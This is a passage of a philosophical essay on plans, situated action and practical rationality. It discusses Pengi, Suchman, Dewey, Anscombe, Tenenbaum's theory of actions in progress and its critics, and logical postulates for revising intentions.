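This counts against planners that wait for a failure, but not against a design with an opportunity analyser, like Bratman and colleagues'. It is harder to explain how such an analyser picks out opportunities, since Agre and Chapman point out that an enormous range of circumstances might count as one. For example, the cook has to see a pan of stock as a possible first course while she is thinking about rice.

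### A penguin without a plan

Agre and Chapman built Pengi to show how an agent could keep taking account of its surroundings without a plan. It plays Pengo, a fast video game in which bees threaten a penguin. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking an ice cube at it, and cubes slide only vertically or horizontally. Three of Pengi's tendencies matter here:

- If a cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee, and no other cube is in the way, it kicks the cube.
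- If the cube in line with a bee is a little way off, it moves towards it.
- If no cube is in line, but one would slide into line by hitting another and stopping, it goes to kick that one first.

In their example, no cube is in line with the bee. A planner might make a four-step plan in which the penguin goes to the left of a cube, kicks it right so that it stops against a second cube, goes round to the top of the first cube, and kicks it down at the bee. Pengi may do exactly the same things, but for different reasons. The planner's executive makes the last kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because it detects that the cube is now in line with the bee. By then, Pengi does not need the fact that the kick completes a longer sequence.

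If the bee flies off after the first kick, the executive can respond only if it has been checking for this, as it must for everything else that could spoil the plan. Pengi just responds to the new arrangement. It briefly had something like a subgoal, to get the cube in line, but it doesn't need to drop that subgoal because it never stored it.

Pengi therefore shows that an agent can go through a sequence of steps that looks planned, and change course sensibly partway through, without having a plan. It also takes opportunities without waiting for something to fail. But it recognises only the patterns its designers wired in, so it can do only the activities they anticipated. They admit that it regularly does silly things in situations they hadn't yet covered.

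### Tasks that take days

Everything that matters in Pengo is on the screen. Vera and Simon describe a puzzle that shows why this helps so much. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a pile of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway house. She may move only one disk at a time and may never put a disk on a smaller one. One way to solve it is to keep a list of subgoals in memory and work through them. Another is to look at the pegs and follow two rules:

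1. Find the largest disk that isn't yet on the final peg. If it can go there, move it.
2. If something is in the way, find the largest disk blocking the move, and try to put that on the remaining peg instead. If it is blocked too, apply the rule again.

A player has to move three disks from peg A to peg C. The large disk can't move because the medium one is on top of it. The medium disk should go to B, but the small one is on top of it, so she moves the small disk to C. She looks again and sees that the medium disk can now go to B. The small disk then joins it there, and the large disk is free to go to C. She never has to remember a subgoal from one move to the next, because she can work it out from where the disks are. If someone moves a disk while she is out of the room, she can still work out her next move from the new arrangement.

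This works only as long as the agent can tell what to do next from the present state of the world. Vera and Simon report a study by Jill Larkin of people making coffee, in which 70 of the 100 errors occurred because something important was out of sight, such as whether the pot was already full. An agent that relies on looking is likely to make mistakes in such situations.

A task that takes days has many more steps that the agent's surroundings don't prompt than a short task does. Suppose a cook must order a cheese on Wednesday to have it for Saturday's dinner. Nothing in her kitchen on Wednesday shows that guests are coming on Saturday or that the shop needs three days. A note on the fridge would make the order visible, but the note is an instruction for reaching a goal, so it is part of a plan. Language-model agents that choose one step at a time face a similar difficulty.

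Agre and Chapman say that most activities need more memory than Pengo and have more complex goals, and that if the game got harder, Pengi might sometimes need to consult a plan. Phoenix, a system Vera and Simon describe, shows one way to combine plans with reflexes. It fights simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Each bulldozer has reflexes that move it away from the flames in seconds, while a separate component makes plans that can take hours to carry out. Phoenix's designers believed that reflexes alone couldn't manage equipment or bring several bulldozers to the same place. They didn't prove this, but Pengi gives us no reason to doubt it.

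### Pengi's symbols

Vera and Simon argue that situated action is not an alternative to cognitive science's usual account of thought as symbol processing. They define a symbol as a pattern that can stand for something. The program Pengi keeps track of "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which may be a different bee from one moment to the next. Agre and Chapman contrast this with a traditional representation, in which BEE-34 is always the same bee. Vera and Simon reply that "the-bee-I-am-chasing" is still a symbol, just as "this" and "she" are symbols even though what they refer to changes.

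They add that symbolic systems such as Phoenix and Navlab were already responding to changing circumstances. Navlab, a robot vehicle, drove a half-mile suburban route with three intersections, and in other tests travelled at over 40 miles an hour on a public highway. In one version, a neural network steered the vehicle but couldn't select a left turn to reach a destination, so a module with a map handled such decisions.

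These examples refute the claim that symbolic systems can't cope with a changing world. But the argument about Pengi's symbols doesn't show that Pengi has a plan. Vera and Simon use "symbol" so broadly that they count the information in DNA as symbolic. They also say that people often act without planning, when something they see triggers a response directly. An agent can have a symbol for the bee it is chasing and still have no representation of the next four steps. Agre and Chapman mainly objected to plans that control the agent, and they could concede the point about symbols without dropping that objection.

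In the second edition, Suchman answers that her basic argument still holds. She argues that any representation of what people should do, symbolic or not, relies on them to do things that it can't fully specify. In the 1985 report, she supports a similar point with an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The more exactness he demanded, the more they had to explain, until they told him the task was impossible.

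Vera and Simon would say that nobody needs such a list. Old Mother Hubbard could see that her cupboard was bare without listing the foods that weren't in it. A driver who follows the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn left" needs further rules for picking out the road where it forks, but not a full description of every road. Without those rules she may do the wrong thing, as people often do.

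So both sides agree that no plan covers everything, but they still disagree about whether stored rules fill the gaps. The example of Garfinkel's students doesn't settle this, because people can follow rules that they couldn't write down. Vera and Simon also come close to Suchman's view of plans in places. Their chess master looks many moves ahead only to help her choose the next one. She isn't committed to the rest of the plan, and she analyses the position again after her opponent has replied.

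One finding fits Suchman's picture badly. People new to the Tower of Hanoi often solve it by looking at the disks, and as they improve they tend to start planning the moves of whole piles. They plan more as they gain skill, whereas skill in driving seems to make deliberate steps unnecessary.

### Actors who keep planning

Twenty-six years after Agre and Chapman, some leading researchers on automated planning made a similar complaint about their own field. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) write that the field has produced many planners but very few actors, by which they mean systems that deliberate about what they are doing while they do it. They say that "actors are not mere plan executors", but unlike Suchman, they conclude that actors need to plan more, and to do so throughout the action.

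Their example is a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra. Before leaving, he chooses a flight to Sydney, works out roughly how to get to and from the airports, and buys some of the tickets. Then he stops planning, although he hasn't decided where to eat in Milan or how to find the bus in Sydney. He only needs to be confident that he can settle these things on the way. Once he sets off, "take the train" becomes buying a ticket, finding the platform and finding a seat. He skips lunch because he has no time. A delay in Hong Kong makes him miss the last connection to Canberra, so he has to revise the plan.

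Ghallab and colleagues draw two principles from this. The actor should deliberate at several levels, so that a single step at one level becomes a task to work out at the level below. It should also keep planning as it acts, and leave its plans partial as long as mistakes would be less trouble than thorough planning. In another example, the port of Bremen handles every car by the same six steps: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat and deliver. Finding this plan doesn't take a computer, but it is hard to turn "store" into something that ships, gates and trucks can do today, when a car may be damaged or a storage area full.

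This meets several of Agre and Chapman's objections. The high-level plan needs little detail, because the actor adds it when it knows more, and when something unexpected happens, the actor revises the plan at the level affected. Ghallab and colleagues also want an actor to revise its plan if things turn out easier than it predicted. This might still not cover the soup, since the cook had made no prediction about soup that could turn out false. They leave such opportunities to what they call goal reasoning, in which an actor reviews its goals as circumstances change, and they list this among the open problems. They also list the problem of connecting symbols to objects, which Agre and Chapman raised with the suitcase.

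Their paper shows that people can accept most of the criticism of the view that plans are programs and still give planning a central place. It sets out a programme of research, so it doesn't show that the actors it describes work better than the alternatives.

### Plans that cause without settling everything

Those who view plans as a resource still accept that plans exist. Suchman says that people make plans and find them useful, and Agre and Chapman insist that many activities require them.

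It is less clear whether Suchman denies that plans cause action. She writes that they are "not the generative mechanism of action", and Vera and Simon take her to mean that plans have no causal effect on what people do. If she means this, she is wrong. Agre's visitors turned left up the hill because he had told them to, and if he had told them to turn right, they would presumably have gone somewhere else. A resource that never affected what people did would be no use to them. Agre and Chapman say more carefully that a plan doesn't *directly* determine what an agent does.

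The claim that holds up best is that a plan doesn't by itself settle everything the agent does. Bratman, Pollock, and Ghallab and colleagues would agree. They could also say that the visitors were executing a plan, because the visitors did what was in the directions and did it because of the directions. Agre and Chapman think AI took the word "execution" mainly from Miller, Galanter and Pribram, and would rather drop it because it suggests following a plan exactly. Part of the disagreement is therefore over how strictly to use the word. In the loose sense, the cook can be executing her plan for dinner when she chooses peas.

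Agre and Chapman disagree with Bratman more substantially when they say that an agent is "continually redeciding what to do". They treat a plan as equal to other resources, such as a string round your finger, the arrangement of your equipment and your feelings. Bratman's cook normally turns down her friend's invitation to a film without weighing it against the dinner, whereas Agre and Chapman's cook would consider both the plan and how much she feels like going out.

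Their own evidence doesn't favour them here. Pengi has no plans to stick to, and the visitors worked out their route street by street but, as far as we know, never reconsidered going to the subway. Their recordings of people playing another video game, Gauntlet, are more helpful. One player told the other not to go below a certain line, because monsters would come round the corner. Later both crossed it, though neither had withdrawn the instruction, because they understood that it was now time to go after the monsters. The instruction had settled where they could go for a while, and it lapsed when it had served its purpose. This is compatible with Bratman's view, though he might ask whether the players had reconsidered or had understood from the start that the instruction was temporary.

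In these cases, people know what they are trying to do, even if they improvise the means. But Suchman says that people often don't know beforehand, at least in any detail, what outcome they want. They come across one they like and then treat it as what they were after all along. If the cook didn't know what kind of dinner she wanted until she tasted the stock, she had left part of her goal open as well as the means.

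## The view that ends take shape in the course of acting

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought that people normally leave their goals open like this. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he used the term "end-in-view" for a foreseen result that an agent uses to direct what she is doing now. He held that ends-in-view arise during activity and change with it. For instance, people threw and shot at things before they had targets. They noticed the results, began to aim for some of them, and eventually set up targets to make shooting more effective and interesting.

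If Dewey is right, the cook couldn't have had a complete plan at four o'clock, however well she knew the shop, because she hadn't finished deciding what the plan was for. Some philosophers have developed this idea by studying how people deliberate about ends. Others have argued that what the agent is in the middle of doing is enough to unify an action, without a plan. Sergio Tenenbaum's theory draws on both.

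### Deliberating about ends

Aristotle says that people deliberate about what leads to an end and not about the end itself. His example is a doctor, who doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai argued the opposite in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). One reason to agree with him is that two means to the same end usually differ in how they affect other things the agent cares about, so she can't choose between them without deciding how much those things matter.

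David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975) that Aristotle's phrase is broad enough to cover working out what an end consists in. Someone may want an amusing evening but have only a vague idea of what that would be. Before she can look for means, she has to specify an evening that she could bring about and would be happy with.

Dewey argued that people should also revise their ends in light of the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discusses Charles Lamb's comic story about people who first taste roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down more houses to get more pork. They treat the value of the pork as fixed, whatever they must destroy to get it. A sensible person reconsiders what she wants when she learns what getting it involves. If the cook finds that risotto will keep her at the stove while her friends talk in the next room,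 she may decide that she wanted their company more than an impressive dish.

#### Specifying an end and replacing it

Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), describes a way of changing an end without giving it up, which he calls specification. Roughly, a new end specifies an old one if it meets these conditions:

- Any way of achieving the new end would also achieve the old one.
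- The new end adds detail about what is to happen, or when, where, how or for whom.
- The added detail is relevant to the old end.

Let E be the set of outcomes that would achieve the old end, and E′ the set that would achieve the new one. The first condition requires every member of E′ to belong to E. "Give them a good dinner without rice" therefore specifies "give them a good dinner". "Take them to the cinema" replaces that end, because she could take them to the cinema and leave them hungry.

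The test is harder to apply if the old end was vague. Suppose the cook wants, at four o'clock, to give her friends a proper dinner. At six she tastes the stock and decides to serve soup and bread by the fire. At four she would have said that a proper dinner needs a main course and a table, but now she thinks soup by the fire is just what a proper dinner should be. She has replaced her end if we go by her earlier opinion, but specified it if we go by her later one. The set E had no definite boundary, so we can't use the condition to decide which is right.

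If she wanted a proper dinner so that her friends would feel looked after, then soup by the fire is another way of doing that, and she has replaced a subgoal while keeping the end above it. But if she had never thought about why she wanted a proper dinner, there may be no fact about whether she kept her end. Her later opinion shouldn't decide every such case, because she could then turn any replacement into a specification by changing her mind about what "proper" means.

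#### Acting before knowing what would count as success

Wiggins's deliberator finds an adequate description of her end before she looks for means. Dyck (2024), in *Inquiry in Action*, argues that an agent can begin acting without one. Some actions start from an intention that doesn't yet supply necessary conditions for performing them, and the agent discovers at least some of these conditions along the way. Dyck calls this problem-oriented agency, because the agent faces a problem she can't at first represent adequately. This is close to Dewey's view. As Luntley points out in *What's the Problem with Dewey?*, Dewey thinks inquiry begins with a problem. A songwriter may know that a verse is wrong without knowing what would make it right, and may find out only by trying lines.

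Dyck also argues that someone who carries out a definite intention and ignores feedback that might transform it can fall short of full agency. On this view, the cook who sticks to risotto after tasting the stock may need to explain herself, whereas suspicion usually falls on people who change their goals midway.

A planner could reply that the songwriter does have a definite intention, which is to answer the question of what to do about the verse. *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) defends an account of this kind, on which a person begins to inquire when she intends to answer a question and acts in service of that intention. The songwriter would then have a definite goal, but it would guide her as little as the cook's standing policy of thinking of something else when nothing works, and she would still have to discover what a good answer would be like.

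### The action as what unites the steps

Perhaps the steps of an action don't need a finished plan to unify them. G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests an alternative. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Suppose someone asks the cook why she is blocking the aisle. If she says she hadn't realised she was, she has rejected the question, so she isn't blocking it intentionally. If she says "no particular reason", she has accepted the question, even though she gives no reason.

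Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he can say that he is operating a pump. He is operating the pump to fill a house's water tank, and he is filling the tank with water he knows someone has contaminated, to poison the people in the house. Anscombe thinks the man is doing one thing, which has four descriptions. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is already doing.

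The descriptions stop applying where success can no longer be taken for granted. A woman on a train to London can say she is going there *in order to* make her uncle change his will, but it would be odd for her to say that she is making him change it.

The cook's answers form a series too. She is picking up peas because she is buying a vegetable, because she is making risotto, because she is giving a dinner. If there had been mushrooms, only the first answer would have been different. When the guest turns out not to eat rice, the third answer changes, but "giving a dinner" still explains why she is in the kitchen. If the guests cancel, she can no longer give that answer when someone asks why she is laying the table.

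#### Doing something without having done it

Michael Thompson developed Anscombe's idea in *Life and Action* (2008). He starts from explanations like "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette", which explain one action by another that is still in progress. An action can be in progress without ever being completed, so "She is making dinner" can be true at five o'clock even if there is no dinner at eight.

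According to Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, Thompson treats an action in progress as something general, and thinks that there is a particular action only once the agent has completed it. If so, the steps can change along the way. When a cook is making dinner at five, nothing about making dinner fixes in advance that she will buy mushrooms, and by eight she may have made it with peas instead.

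Thompson's view also bears on when an action begins. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, describes someone who looks in the fridge, goes to the shop for missing ingredients and then breaks some eggs. Most of us would hesitate to say that he was already making an omelette when he opened the fridge. Thompson and others argue that a single process had already begun, and that it is somewhat arbitrary to say it started with the first egg. The cook's trip to the shop can therefore be part of making dinner, even though nothing is on the stove yet.

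A defender of the planning view will ask what makes it true that the cook is making dinner as she stands at the empty crate. She isn't cooking, and she doesn't know what she will buy. Her answer to "Why are you here?" may express a very partial plan. Anscombe's followers can reply that we understand what it is to intend to make dinner only by understanding what it is to be making it. But they don't have to count every stretch of purposeful behaviour as a single action. If the cook's final answer to a series of "Why?" questions changes every few minutes, she has been doing several things, even if she did each one purposefully.

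### Tenenbaum's theory

Tenenbaum bases his "extended theory of rationality" on actions in progress. It is a theory of instrumental rationality, which is rationality in the pursuit of whatever ends one has. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, contrasts it with decision theory as follows.

| | Decision theory | Tenenbaum's theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reasons from | Preferences at a moment | Something she is doing |
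| What she reasons to | A choice | Something else she is doing |
| How she gets there | By maximising expected utility | By taking sufficient means to her end |
| What she must avoid | Preferences that violate the axioms | Pursuing ends that she can't achieve together |

An example of reasoning in the right-hand column is "I am making a cake, so I am making the batter". Both the premise and the conclusion are actions that take time. A theory of this kind shouldn't tell people what to care about, so Tenenbaum wants it to allow for indeterminate ends, which leave partly open what would count as achieving them.

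Haase lists three ways such ends are indeterminate on Tenenbaum's account. Their content is vague, the agent's first idea of them doesn't rule out every result she would find unacceptable, and she hasn't settled in advance how good the result must be. The cook, for example, hasn't decided exactly what makes a meal a dinner, never thought to exclude cold risotto, and doesn't know how much lumpiness she would tolerate.

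#### The cake and the radio

Tenenbaum imagines turning on the oven, checking on the cat, whipping eggs, listening to the radio and measuring flour. He is baking a cake the whole time, but checking on the cat and listening to the radio aren't means to the cake. He calls baking a "gappy" action because it contains intervals in which he does unrelated things. The end still restricts what he may do during these gaps. If a friend phones to ask for help with moving house, he has to say no because he is baking a cake.

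He can't listen to the radio forever, either, but it is hard to believe that any single millisecond of listening makes the difference between an acceptable cake and an unacceptable one. If he enjoys the programme, he may prefer at every moment to listen for one more millisecond, and if he always acts on that preference, he will never bake the cake.

Tenenbaum concludes that a rational agent must sometimes have permission not to do what she most prefers at the moment, and that she must use this permission often enough to achieve her end. There is no rule for exactly when to use it. She acts rationally if she stops at any point that clearly leaves time for both a decent cake and a decent amount of radio.

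From this he derives what he calls the nonsupervenience thesis, that whether an agent is rational over an interval doesn't depend only on whether she is rational at each moment within it. Suppose one baker turns the radio off after twenty minutes and another after four hours, when it is far too late. Both act permissibly at each moment, but only the first is rational over the whole afternoon.

Tenenbaum allows that there may be a last moment at which it is still possible to bake a good cake, but says that an agent with no way of knowing when it is can't use it as a guide. If the oven switched itself off at nine, however, she could work out the latest time to start.

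#### The self-torturer

He also defends the thesis with a puzzle by Warren Quinn. A scientist fits a woman with a device that gives her permanent electric shocks. The scientist offers her $100,000 each time she moves it up a setting, but she can't move it back down. She can hardly tell one setting from the next, so each offer looks worth taking. But if the device has 1,000 settings and she takes every offer, she will have about $100 million but be in such agony that she would gladly return the money to be free of it.

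According to Tenenbaum, decision theory implies that there is a last setting at which she may stop, and that accepting the next offer would be irrational. Suppose this is setting 25, and someone else has a bad back that already causes exactly as much pain. A company offers him $100,000 for a single test of a cosmetic that will raise his pain to the level of setting 26. He can't feel the difference, and he wants the money for a new kitchen. It seems absurd to call him irrational for accepting, but Tenenbaum thinks decision theory implies that he is.

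His own theory can explain why the cases differ. The woman faces a series of offers that threatens her end of living without much pain, so she is permitted to refuse one of them. The man faces a single offer that makes no noticeable difference to that end. The cook's position is more like the woman's, because one more change to the menu won't spoil dinner, but she can't go on making changes all evening.

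### Whether intentions are actions with a gap at the start

Bratman gave intentions about the future norms of their own, but in *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum says that the main role in the theory of practical rationality should go back to actions. His case for dispensing with future-directed intentions can be put in four steps:

1. Someone who is baking a cake already has to take sufficient means to it, and to avoid anything incompatible with it during the gaps.
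2. An agent can start on an action in smaller and smaller ways. She can begin painting a fence by painting a yard of it, or a foot, or an inch.
3. Forming an intention to paint it is the limiting case, in which the gap comes before any of the painting.
4. So requirements on intentions about the future either follow from the requirements on actions in progress or aren't genuine.

The argument is that a theory of rationality needs no special principles for intentions, even if people form them. The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action III*, an earlier and shorter version of Tenenbaum's summary, credits Bratman with showing that desires and preferences can't account for action over time, but denies that adding another mental state solves the problem.

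Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, challenges the third step. He imagines deciding to swim in a race tomorrow. He believes he must register online, and registration is about to close, but he still doesn't intend to register. This seems irrational even if he has done nothing towards swimming. Tenenbaum can say that Brunero is already pursuing the race and that this pursuit begins with a gap. But if Brunero never takes any means, there are no active parts for the gap to come before. He compares the gap to the hole in a doughnut, which disappears when someone eats the doughnut.

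Tenenbaum answers that the swimmer has usually done something. If he turned down a party because of the race, he has already taken a means to swimming in it. If he has done nothing, his state may still be incoherent, but perhaps only because his beliefs conflict. Someone who intends to swim normally believes he will, and this swimmer also believes he won't unless he registers. Tenenbaum separates the two kinds of incoherence by imagining a climber who intends to reach the top of Everest without believing she will get there. She believes she needs expensive equipment, but buys the budget kit, hoping she is wrong. Tenenbaum thinks this may be coherent.

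The example only partly helps him. The climber isn't sure that the expensive equipment is necessary, whereas the swimmer knows that nobody can race without registering. The swimmer seems to have failed to do something about the race, not just to have beliefs that don't fit together. Brunero proposes letting both intentions and actions generate requirements. This would remove the theory's claim that only actions matter, but change little else.

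### Revising ends too easily

When two ends conflict, Tenenbaum's theory requires the agent to change or drop at least one of them, but doesn't specify which. He imagines someone who has devoted her life to singing and then takes up marathon running. On her first training run, she finds that panting spoils her singing and that stopping to hit a note spoils the run. The theory permits her to give up either pursuit, or to do a lot of one and a little of the other.

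Paul (2023, *Rational powers and inaction*) thinks this permits too much. Sometimes an agent can do well enough at everything she is committed to, but at other times she should give something up and instead lowers her standards until she is doing everything badly. Paul thinks this is partly a failure of instrumental rationality, because lowering your standards that far isn't an effective way to achieve your ends.

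In Tenenbaum's own example of the problem, two cowards are looking for the Holy Grail when they hear that a fearsome rabbit is guarding the way. Sticker keeps the end of fetching the Grail, but spends the rest of her life taking a few steps forward and running back. Shifter tells herself that the Grail is a trinket she never needed and goes home. Sticker fails to take the means to her end, while Shifter always avoids this failure by dropping an end as soon as it frightens her.

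According to Tenenbaum, Shifter lacks an instrumental virtue even though she never acts irrationally. He compares this with the odd way he holds a pen, which prevents him from writing with fountain pens. As long as he avoids fountain pens, he writes as well as anyone, but his ability to write is still limited.

Paul replies that to speak of virtues is to describe a pattern of behaviour, and she wants to know what produces it. A principle against giving up ends too readily could produce it, even if the principle is stricter than necessary. This objection matters for any view on which ends take shape during action. If the cook may decide at eight that whatever is on the table is the dinner she wanted, she can't fail. She plausibly needs some resistance to changing her standards, whether we call it a virtue or a principle.

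Chrisoula Andreou suggests another limit on revision. As Tenenbaum reports her view, people can rank meals from worse to better and also classify them as awful, all right, excellent or superb. He agrees that these categories help an agent revise an end. He imagines planning a superb meal in Copenhagen, finding that it would use up the money for a new car and a very comfortable retirement, and settling for an excellent meal near home. But he doubts that an agent can always apply such categories to a combination of ends, such as a certain amount of money together with a certain amount of pain.

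Categories would at least make some changes in the cook's standard visible. If she set out to give an excellent dinner and settles for one that is merely all right, she has lowered her standard. Categories help less with the soup by the fire, because she may sincerely think it is excellent.

#### Trying

Tenenbaum also thinks that uncertainty can change what an agent is doing. During the pandemic, he began arranging a trip to Rio de Janeiro and found that he didn't know whether he could get there and back on the available dates. From then on, he says, he could no longer be travelling to Rio, but he could adopt the end of *trying* to travel there. His theory doesn't require him to adopt that end.

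Paul doubts that trying is a separate end with a lower standard of success. Someone who isn't sure she can finish tomorrow's marathon has a reason not to stay out all night at a party, because the party would stop her from finishing, even if she could still try. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, adds that if you are on your way to meet someone at her office and learn that she may be out, you can't rationally give up at once when the meeting matters and trying would take little effort. Tenenbaum accepts this if the meeting serves another end, such as your friendship with her. If it doesn't, he thinks instrumental rationality allows you to go home.

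The cook is uncertain in this way for most of the evening. If she were only trying to make dinner whenever she had a doubt about the mushrooms, her action would change each time a doubt arose or was resolved. It seems simpler to say that she is making dinner throughout, with varying confidence that she will succeed.

### Guidance at each moment

Tenenbaum says that his principles guide action, and Mayr asks how they can. Mayr imagines wanting to read *War and Peace* during a beach holiday. On every occasion he would rather swim, and he could always read later. The principle requires him to read enough over the holiday, but it never requires him to read on any particular occasion.

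Tenenbaum replies that this is all the guidance there is. A skydiver at the open door of a plane has to jump before the guide closes it. She may take a moment to collect herself, and no principle could determine exactly when she should bend her knees. The example is convincing about exact instants but less so about the holiday, because the skydiver can feel her time running out, while the reader may not notice until the last week.

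Mayr bases a further objection on a case in Tenenbaum's book. A man starts writing a book and wastes the first days watching football. He then adopts some policies about when to work, and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum holds that the man was never irrational in relation to the book, since he wrote it by competently pursuing that end. Mayr replies that during those first days the man couldn't rely on finding a way to work, so he couldn't tell whether he was complying with the principle, and a principle he can apply only in hindsight doesn't seem to guide him.

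Andreou offers a way to locate the fault earlier. An agent may be irrational at a moment because of a longer activity she is engaged in, such as frittering away her life. Tenenbaum answers that someone who turns back halfway across a street had been crossing it, but someone who wastes a year and then reforms had not been frittering away her life. So while she watches television, it isn't yet settled that she is frittering her life away.

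That seems right about the phrase, but it again makes whether the agent is rational now depend on what she does later, which is what Mayr objected to. Mayr would rather say that the writer was irrational until he could expect to do enough later. This fits the cook too. If she knows at five that she has time for both the radio and the risotto, she can relax. If she has no idea, she is taking a risk, and a successful dinner doesn't show that the risk was sensible.

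### Parts and wholes

Haase questions the structure that all these examples share. On Tenenbaum's account, an agent performs the active parts of a larger action for the sake of completing it or keeping it going. Haase thinks this fits writing a paper, where each sentence belongs with the ones before, but not eating gummy bears for pleasure. The ones he has already eaten "are nothing to my current pursuit", so the next one doesn't contribute to a larger whole.

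Tenenbaum replies that his theory can account for the difference between a planned snack and casual eating. Someone having a planned snack of gummy bears, milk and espresso needs to make sure there are enough gummy bears. A casual eater doesn't, because eating each one is a separate activity. This seems a fair answer.

Policies are harder for Tenenbaum to deal with, though he also treats them as long actions with gaps. In Haase's example, a policy of breaking up fights, the active parts would presumably be the occasions when you break one up. But if nobody around you is fighting, you don't have to look for a fight, or start one, to keep the policy going. And when you follow a policy again after a lapse, it makes little sense to ask whether it is the same one as before, though you could ask this about someone's crossing of a street. Haase compares a policy with a person's general conduct,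 which shows in what she does when an occasion arises.

This objection mostly doesn't affect Tenenbaum's account of making dinner, because making dinner has a beginning, parts and an end. But it suggests that the action in progress can't unify everything a person does for a reason. When a cook changes the menu because she never serves rice to a guest who dislikes it, she is following a policy that applies to other dinners too.

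### Whether intermediate policies bring plans back

Tenenbaum accepts that people often can't pursue a long-term end just by doing enough towards it. They need what he calls intermediate policies, such as reading ten pages before breakfast or staying off social media until they have written a thousand words. Such a policy is a plan by any ordinary standard, because it represents what to do to reach a goal and the agent adopts it beforehand to limit what she will do later.

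Tenenbaum can still give intermediate policies a smaller role than Bratman does, treating them as one more means to an end. If someone drops her policy for reading a novel but finishes the novel anyway, she wasn't irrational in relation to the novel, though she may have been in relation to the policy if she was still pursuing it when she broke it. Mayr reports that, according to Tenenbaum's book, a more perfectly rational agent wouldn't need such policies and would avoid them because they make her less flexible.

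Suppose the self-torturer decides in advance to stop at setting 25. Bratman thinks she should stop there, because she can reasonably expect to continue to setting 1,000 if she abandons this decision. Tenenbaum questions that expectation, since she might stop at 26 or 30, which would also be acceptable. Mayr answers that the agony is so bad that even a significant risk of not stopping is a good reason to keep to 25. Without that risk, he says, she would never have needed the plan.

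Tenenbaum largely agrees with Mayr about people who expect to fail. If an agent expects to act irrationally without a stricter policy, she takes sufficient means to her end only if she adopts one. But Tenenbaum is uneasy that this requires her to treat her own future behaviour as she would treat rain in a forecast. Someone who gives up skydiving because she has decided that she is a coward and will never jump seems to be excusing herself, but she isn't facing the facts if she ignores her cowardice completely.

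Actual people will still often need plans. The cook may have to decide to turn the radio off at half past six, because she knows she will put it off if she only tells herself "soon". But Tenenbaum's theory can explain without that decision why shopping, making stock and changing the vegetable belong to one action, since she did them all because she was making dinner. She can move the deadline to a quarter to seven without starting a new action, as long as she still leaves enough time to cook.

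## What a revision keeps, and when the result is a new plan

On Tenenbaum's theory, the cook's shopping and stirring belong together because she was making dinner the whole time. This alone doesn't show that she was executing one *plan* the whole time. If most of the plan she had at four o'clock survives her changes, we can reasonably say that she is still executing it. But "execution" would mean nothing if we still said this after she had replaced every part of the plan.

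The dispute therefore depends on what an agent keeps when she changes a subgoal. Computer scientists have studied this in some detail, because a robot that gets new orders needs a rule for handling its old ones.

### Revising intentions like beliefs

Logicians already had a theory of how to change one's beliefs, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It consists of postulates, or conditions that any rational revision should meet. Let ψ be a formula that sums up the agent's old beliefs, φ the news, and ψ ∘ φ her revised beliefs. Three of the main postulates are:

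- ψ ∘ φ implies φ, so she accepts the news.
- If ψ and φ are compatible, ψ ∘ φ is equivalent to ψ ∧ φ, so she adds the news and gives up nothing.
- If φ is consistent, so is ψ ∘ φ.

Intentions complicate this, because what an agent expects to happen depends partly on what she intends to do. The AI researcher Drew McDermott illustrated the problem with Dudley, who sees Nell tied to a railway track and plans to free her. Once he has the plan, he believes the train won't hit her. But then he has no reason to free her, so he drops the plan, and she is in danger again.

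According to *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on intention revision, Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues dealt with this in 2007 by separating strong beliefs, which don't depend on the agent's intentions, from weak beliefs, which do. Dudley strongly believes that the train will hit Nell if nobody moves her, but only weakly believes that she will be safe. If he plans from his strong beliefs, he keeps his reason to free her.

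In 2010, Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Yoav Shoham proposed postulates for revising intentions together with beliefs. *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, by van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), gives the fullest version. It describes an agent's state as a pair (ψ, I), where ψ sums up her strong beliefs and I is a set of intentions. Each intention (a, t) is to do action a at time t, and she can intend only one action for each time. The state is coherent if her beliefs allow her to do everything in I, with some choice of actions for the times she has left free.

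Suppose she adopts a new intention i, and her set of intentions changes from I to I′. The postulates are:

| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| (ψ, I′) is coherent | She must not believe that she can't do everything she now intends |
| If (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′ | The new intention takes precedence, even if every old one has to go |
| If (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′ | If everything fits together, she drops nothing |
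| I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i} | She adds nothing except the new intention |
| If I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}, then (ψ, I″) is not coherent | She drops nothing that she could have kept alongside the rest |

If the agent gets news at the same time, she revises her beliefs before her intentions. Her intentions don't affect her strong beliefs, which rules out wishful thinking.

For example, a household robot called Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1. It then adopts the intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 1, but it can't afford both the equipment and the food. The new intention takes precedence, so the postulates require Bobby to drop both old ones. It can't cook because buying the equipment takes up time 1, and it can't buy the food because it needs the money for the equipment.

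#### What "minimal" means

These postulates express an idea of minimal change. Van Zee and colleagues prove that an agent who obeys them, together with the postulates for belief, revises in two steps. Her old beliefs give a ranking of the ways the world might be, and she first adopts the highest-ranked ones that fit the new information. A selection function then determines which intentions she keeps.

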